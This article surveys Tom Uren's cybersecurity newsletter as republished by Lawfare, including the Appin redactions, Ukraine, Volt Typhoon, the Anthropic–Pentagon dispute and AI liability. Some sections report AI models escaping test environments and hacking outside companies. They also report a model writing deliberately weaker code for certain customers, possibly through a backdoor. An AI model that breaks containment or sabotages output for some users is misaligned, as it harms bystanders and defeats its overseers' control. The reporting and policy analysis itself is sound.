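Lawfare edits the newsletter fairly lightly. It publishes each edition on Friday, a day after the original, and adjusts the headlines. The May 2026 edition about AI regulation, for example, became Uren's *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (2026). The November 2023 versions keep the reasons to be cheerful, the "Shorts" and the podcast plugs. Lostri also left in Uren's jokes, such as "I mean, this is very serious, but lol," about a ransomware attack that forced the American arm of China's largest bank to propose sending trading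 data on a USB stick.

Those 2023 versions have no sponsored interview and no sponsor's credit, so Lawfare's readers did not see the usual notice of who had paid for the analysis.

The arrangement has lasted well beyond the original twelve months. In autumn 2026, Lawfare was still listing new editions in its *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, including "'Rogue' AI Isn't Going Anywhere".

### The hack-for-hire edition

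The collaboration ran into legal trouble almost immediately. On 16 November 2023 Reuters published "How an Indian startup hacked the world", an investigation of Appin, a New Delhi company. As Reuters (2024) later summarised it, Appin grew from an educational startup into a hack-for-hire business that broke into computers and accounts for paying clients and stole secrets from executives, politicians and wealthy people around the world. According to MuckRock, an American transparency site, representatives of Appin's founders denied this and said that rogue actors had been misusing the company's name.

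A week after the investigation appeared, Uren led his newsletter with it. Lawfare published its version, *The Hack-for-Hire Industry* (2023), on 24 November.

The Association of Appin Training Centers, which claimed to be the successor to Appin's network of franchised schools, had sued Reuters in a New Delhi district court before the story was published. It accused Reuters of damaging the reputations of the schools and their students, which Reuters denied. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American advocacy group, dates a first injunction to 2022. That order prohibited Reuters from reporting anything "defamatory" about the association, and Reuters presumably published because it thought the article wasn't defamatory. On 4 December 2023 the court ordered Reuters to take the article down. Reuters removed it worldwide, said that it stood by its reporting, and appealed.

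On 28 December Lawfare received a letter that cited the court order and demanded that it retract Uren's piece. The letter probably came from the association or someone acting for it, since the association sent similar requests to MuckRock and the technology blog Techdirt.

Lawfare kept the piece online without retracting it, but redacted the material that Uren had drawn from the Reuters article and added a note explaining why. Most of the first half of the item is now bracketed Xs. Lawfare said in the note that neither it nor Seriously Risky Business took a position on the Indian case, and that the redactions would stay "pending further developments".

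The redacted version kept the material that rested on other sources, including a 2020 report by Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, on a hacking firm called BellTrox, and findings by Meta, Facebook's owner, about another firm. It also kept Uren's conclusion that the industry undermines the rule of law. The redaction wasn't thorough, because one sentence still describes the firm in Meta's report as an offshoot of "Applin", evidently a misspelling of Appin.

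Press freedom advocates thought Lawfare had given in too easily. MuckRock pointed out that the injunction applied only to Reuters and Google, so it did not bind an American website that had summarised the story. Techdirt's *Sorry Appin, We're Not Taking Down Our Article* described Lawfare's decision as especially shocking for a publication about law. Techdirt and MuckRock refused to remove their own articles, with legal support from the digital rights group EFF.

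Lawfare was far from alone, however. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that several European news organisations had changed their stories after complaints on behalf of one of Appin's founders. The Internet Archive also took down its copy of the Reuters article.

Lawfare's decision can be defended in some respects. Uren had no evidence of his own about Appin and was relying on a Reuters article, so once that article was offline, readers could no longer check his summary against it. Lawfare is also a nonprofit, and even a lawsuit it was bound to win could be expensive. Techdirt's *Lawmakers Ask Lutnick To Blacklist Appin* conceded a similar point about smaller publications, which often lack the lawyers to fight. Lawfare also told its readers what it had removed and why, when it could have deleted the item quietly.

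On 3 October 2024, the same New Delhi court lifted its injunction because the association had not yet shown even a preliminary case for interfering with journalism. Reuters put the investigation back on its website later that month, although the lawsuit was still pending. According to Techdirt's *A Win For Press Freedom*, the only addition to the restored article is a statement that there is no suggestion that genuine students of the training centres took part in hacking.

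That removed the main reason for the redactions, since anyone can now read the original. Lawfare's copy of Uren's article was still redacted in July 2026.

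## What Uren has argued in the newsletter, from state hacking to AI

On 27 January 2022, four weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Uren wrote in Risky Business's newsletter that "cyber war is Not a Thing". He still expected cyber operations to play some role in an invasion. He wrote that they can make an army more effective and occasionally achieve something that conventional force can't, but are no substitute for "the brutal consequences of blowing something up or killing people". He and Hanson had made a similar argument at ASPI in 2018, judging such operations unlikely to be decisive on their own.

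The war has borne this out, since Russia has fought it mainly with artillery, missiles and drones. That is weak confirmation, though, because few specialists thought hackers could take a city. It is harder to say how much hacking helps an army that is already fighting, and Uren updated his coverage of that question as reports came in. On 3 March he saw no evidence that Russia had used cyber operations effectively to support its conventional forces. A week later he led with "interesting — but not conclusive" reports that a destructive attack on the satellite company ViaSat was meant to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. ViaSat's outages began on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and also cut 5,800 German wind turbines off from their monitoring system.

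The ViaSat attack, the best example of the kind of support Uren was looking for, had already happened when he wrote that there was no evidence of such support. He was right about the public evidence, but in the first week of a war that is a poor guide to secret operations. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack that May.

In April 2022 Microsoft argued for taking Russian hacking more seriously, reporting that cyber attacks often coincided with military strikes. On 1 March, for example, a missile hit Kyiv's television tower on the same day that hackers attacked a broadcaster. The timing may indicate coordination, but it doesn't show how much the hacking added to the missile's effect. In December 2023 hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cutting off service to about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the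 attack had little effect on the armed forces.

Two more editions that March were about private companies in the war. Uren thought the American firms that disconnected Russia from the internet were acting understandably but, to a degree, playing into Putin's hands. He also wrote that Elon Musk had, "perhaps without thinking", painted a "big fat military target" on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, because Ukrainian forces were using it for lethal operations. Uren was concerned about the danger to Starlink, but Ukraine's dependence on Musk also turned out to be a problem. Musk later confirmed that he had refused a request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Four years later, Uren returned to the question of who should control a private company's technology in wartime, this time with AI.

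### Chinese companies and Chinese hackers

In the 30 September 2021 edition, Uren argued that Chinese firms are too closely tied to their government to be trusted in critical infrastructure. He wrote that what amounted to a prisoner exchange "proves it". Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them immediately after Meng struck a plea deal and went home.

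The case is strong evidence that Beijing will go to great lengths for Huawei, but the fear about 5G equipment is that Huawei would act on Beijing's behalf. A government may also fight for a prominent citizen without controlling her employer. Still, a company that owes its government such a large favour would find it hard to refuse one in return, and Huawei's defence that nobody had proven any wrongdoing didn't address that. Canada barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in May 2022. Every fact in the argument came from the news, so making it required no inside knowledge.

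Uren's writing on Volt Typhoon draws more on how intelligence agencies work. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that breaks into American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for sabotage rather than to steal secrets. Risky Business published Uren's "Volt Typhoon: Keep Calm and Carry On" in early 2024, just as US agencies released an advisory about the group. By July 2025 American officials sounded calmer than Uren. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency (NSA) said Volt Typhoon's effort had "really failed", and Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the authorities had equipped the whole private sector to hunt for it.

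Uren's *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (2026) is mainly about AI, but in its second item he calls this an "ostrich strategy". That week Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, had reported that Volt Typhoon was still breaking into American utilities. It also described a newer group, Sylvanite, that breaks into electricity, water, and oil and gas companies and passes the access on to other groups, including Volt Typhoon. Uren was "totally unsurprised". He reasoned that states break into infrastructure for strategic reasons, so a campaign continues in some form for as long as the strategy behind it does. In his view, China still has reason to want a way to disrupt the United States in a conflict over Taiwan.

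The officials could reasonably reply that they see classified reporting that Uren doesn't, and that Dragos sells protection to the utilities it says are under attack. Walter may also have been right about the effort she was describing, since Dragos published seven months later and Uren himself argues that such campaigns evolve. He acknowledges that the US has had successes, such as its 2024 disruption of the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices that the group used.

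His practical point holds either way. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the government lacks the power to order them to act against Volt Typhoon, so it can only persuade them. An operator told that the campaign has failed has little reason to spend money looking for it. Uren's remedy is more cooperation from the private sector, which seems modest if the problem is that Washington can't give orders. The obvious next question is whether it should be able to, which he doesn't address in the item.

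### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the main item of that February 2026 edition, Uren wrote about a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Claude was then the only model approved for the department's classified work. Hegseth had reportedly threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. Uren compared these threats to an abusive relationship: "we must have you or no one can."

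Uren had "some sympathy" with Hegseth's position, but not with his methods. Anthropic trains its mainstream models on a document it calls a constitution, and Uren thought parts of it, such as the prohibitions on harming others, were clearly impractical for an army. But Anthropic had said the constitution doesn't apply to special-purpose models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ruled out only two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and autonomous weapons that fire without a human in the loop. Uren thought these limits hardly made Claude a "social justice warrior".

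Uren wanted Congress to make the rules because he saw deciding difficult trade-offs as its job. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had made a similar-sounding argument, calling Anthropic's position undemocratic and saying no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

The two positions differ when Congress has passed no relevant law. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful use", according to the Hoover Institution's introduction to a discussion of the dispute by Dean Ball and the economist Russ Roberts. That formula allows anything Congress has not prohibited. Uren's proposal would settle the matter in the long run, but it leaves open what a company may refuse in the meantime, which was what Hegseth and Amodei were fighting about.

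Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, rejected the charge that Anthropic was being anti-democratic. He called it and two similar charges mediocre arguments "dressed up as a hard truth". The government could have ended the contract but chose to punish the company, which Wiblin thought set a dangerous precedent for dictating how private firms operate. This is a better answer to Michael than to Uren, who never wrote that Anthropic had to sell. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier whose product is already part of classified work has more leverage than an ordinary seller who refuses to sell.

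Uren's most original point was that the two sides disagreed about what Claude is. The Pentagon saw a tool that it could use wherever it liked, while Anthropic saw something more like an entity, in Uren's words an "idiot savant" that needs guidance to work well. He thought the difference would matter more as models take on more important jobs. The armed forces instil military values in their people, so a machine that replaces human decisions would need those values too. On this view, if the constitution is removed from a military model, someone has to write a replacement, a "warrior ethos" that Uren expected to be subtler than any law.

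Uren spent years in a defence agency before making that comparison with military training, but the facts of the dispute come from press reports and public statements. The comparison applies only where the military hands decisions to a machine. A commander who uses Claude to summarise documents can treat it as a tool and leave the judgement to people. Uren's idea also carries a risk, because a department that writes a model's values could leave out the ones that would make it object.

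Uren proposed that Congress pass a few firm rules and otherwise act as a mentor, with "transparency and oversight mechanisms" for both the department and the companies. He didn't say what these mechanisms would be. His old agency's ministerial authorisations and outside inspection would have been a useful model to discuss.

Hegseth carried out the second threat, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A day later, the military reportedly used the company's AI in a major operation in the Middle East, according to WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station. It is hard to argue that a supplier endangers national security while relying on it in combat, a contradiction Uren had anticipated in his joke about the relationship.

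### Who should pay when an AI system hacks someone

During 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among those that announced serious containment failures by August. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May.

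Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, wrote that these incidents were closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented, not "AI magic". He sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told a House committee on 15 September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent complained that they were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported Bessent's message to the companies as "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

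Bessent treated two separate requests as one. An antitrust waiver would let competitors coordinate on safety without facing a claim of collusion, but it wouldn't protect them from lawsuits by companies their models had hacked. Uren relayed Bessent's complaint without separating the two requests, though a reader could support lawsuits over hacking and still favour a waiver.

Commentators disagree about the word "rogue", but less than it first seems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) called the best-known incident an early example of an AI system that had "gone rogue", because it entered another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Uren's view is closer to Klonick's. But the two descriptions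 can both be true of one event, because an AI system can escape human control while the people running it remain responsible for the weak safeguards that let it escape.

A court's decision would depend largely on whether the developer should have foreseen the danger. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy suggests that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would help Uren's case. The first companies can more plausibly say they were surprised, but each new disclosure makes that harder for the next one. Outsiders also can't easily check Uren's claim that reasonable controls would have worked, because it depends on how each test was set up, and the public knows about that mostly from the developers.

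Willison (2026) quotes a simpler rule from security specialist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. In the 2026 incidents the developers were running their own models, so the defendant would be the same as under Uren's argument. But if a customer deploys a model that does damage, Schneier and Sanders' rule would make the customer responsible, while Bessent's wording would still cover the builder.

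The main objection is to making policy through lawsuits. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, argues that litigation is slow and expensive, gives well-meaning developers little useful guidance and often fails the people harmed. Only the largest companies could afford litigation, so smaller ones would leave the market. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that liability could bring the dynamism of the American software industry "to a dramatic halt", since software has developed largely without liability.

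These objections are weaker for the incidents Uren had in mind than for AI in general. The developers involved include some of the richest companies in the world, and the organisations their models hacked were bystanders who had never agreed to any terms of use. Making a company pay for breaking into someone else's network is also a much narrower form of liability than making it pay for every bad answer a chatbot gives. R Street's point about guidance is harder to dismiss, because a verdict several years from now would come too late to help an engineer isolate a test next month.

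Uren's position also assumes that the victims would have a case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubted whether existing US law covers rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that around the end of September a bipartisan group of senators had pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. If the experts are right, most lawsuits would depend on Congress changing the law first.

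### A softer line on Chinese AI

In November 2025 Uren warned that "you'd be brave to use DeepSeek in corporate America". DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company. Research by the security firm CrowdStrike had found that political bias affected the security of AI-written code. Eleven months later, in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) considered a way to make Chinese models acceptable.

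The reason was an experiment by Hirundo, an AI firm, on Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-Coder is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download and alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hirundo asked it to build a secret-storage app for various customers. Of the apps written for an American defence contractor, 70 per cent failed a security benchmark, against 59 per cent for a Chinese one. The model also wrote less secure code for a Hong Kong democracy group. Hirundo then changed the weights to remove the bias, and the gap between the two contractors' results disappeared.

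Uren summed up the possible solution for American companies as "Test, assess, reeducate". He noted that the finding suited Hirundo's business and that even the lower failure rate was high enough to require other checks. He also reported a disagreement about the cause. Hirundo called earlier findings of this kind evidence of backdoors, while CrowdStrike had suggested that training a model to be loyal to the Communist Party in some areas might unintentionally make it perform worse in others.

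Whether the remedy works depends largely on the cause. An accidental bias should show up in tests of ordinary tasks, and retraining can then reduce it. Someone who plants a backdoor would want it to stay inactive until a trigger appears, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss it. Britain had run into a similar problem when it tested Huawei's equipment.

Uren has changed his mind only partly, at most. He didn't withdraw the 2025 warning, and his 2021 argument was about companies in critical infrastructure. An open-weight model also differs from a Chinese phone network in a way that is a fair reason to treat it differently, though Uren doesn't draw the comparison himself. A customer can run the model on its own computers and modify it without the maker's help, whereas a network depends on its supplier for years of updates and repairs. Still, in 2021 Uren thought the tie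 to Beijing was enough to rule a company out, and by 2026 he was willing to give test results some weight.

His other caveat was that OpenAI and Anthropic don't want cheap Chinese competition and would lobby for tighter restrictions. Uren had been just as wary of Anthropic's motives in February, when it accused three Chinese companies of "distillation", or training their own models on Claude's answers. He called the report "a direct call for government assistance". Congress has meanwhile moved towards the harder view, opening an investigation in 2026 into companies that use Chinese models and asking Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding platform Cursor for information.

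### AI in the hands of hackers

In the same October edition, Uren discussed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The US cyber security agency CISA advised organisations to take affected systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, and officials feared that hackers would use AI to turn that information into a working attack within hours. Uren explained that this used to take skill and time, so defenders could usually count on a grace period, but he thought they no longer could.

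The expected wave of attacks didn't come. CrowdStrike found that an attacker had to tailor the method to each target's PHP version and application. In 2018, Hanson and Uren had described much the same limit on precise operations. Uren nevertheless called widespread chaos "inevitable", because AI tools keep finding old flaws. He may be right, but the week's events were weak evidence for this, and AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws first.

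Uren expects professional spies to be more careful with AI than criminals are. In a February 2026 podcast, he and The Grugq discussed how the NSA and its counterparts in allied countries will use it. Uren told newsletter readers that these agencies "place a premium on stealth and won't yolo AI", meaning that they won't turn it loose and hope for the best. His judgement draws on intelligence practice, where an agency that has spent months getting quietly into a network can lose its access through one clumsy command.

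Criminals have less need for stealth. The same edition reported on a Russian-speaking hacker who had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, mostly through weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet. If Uren is right about the agencies, the public will hear much more about this kind of hacking than about the agencies' more careful use of AI, and will have trouble judging how far the NSA or its Chinese equivalent has got with it.
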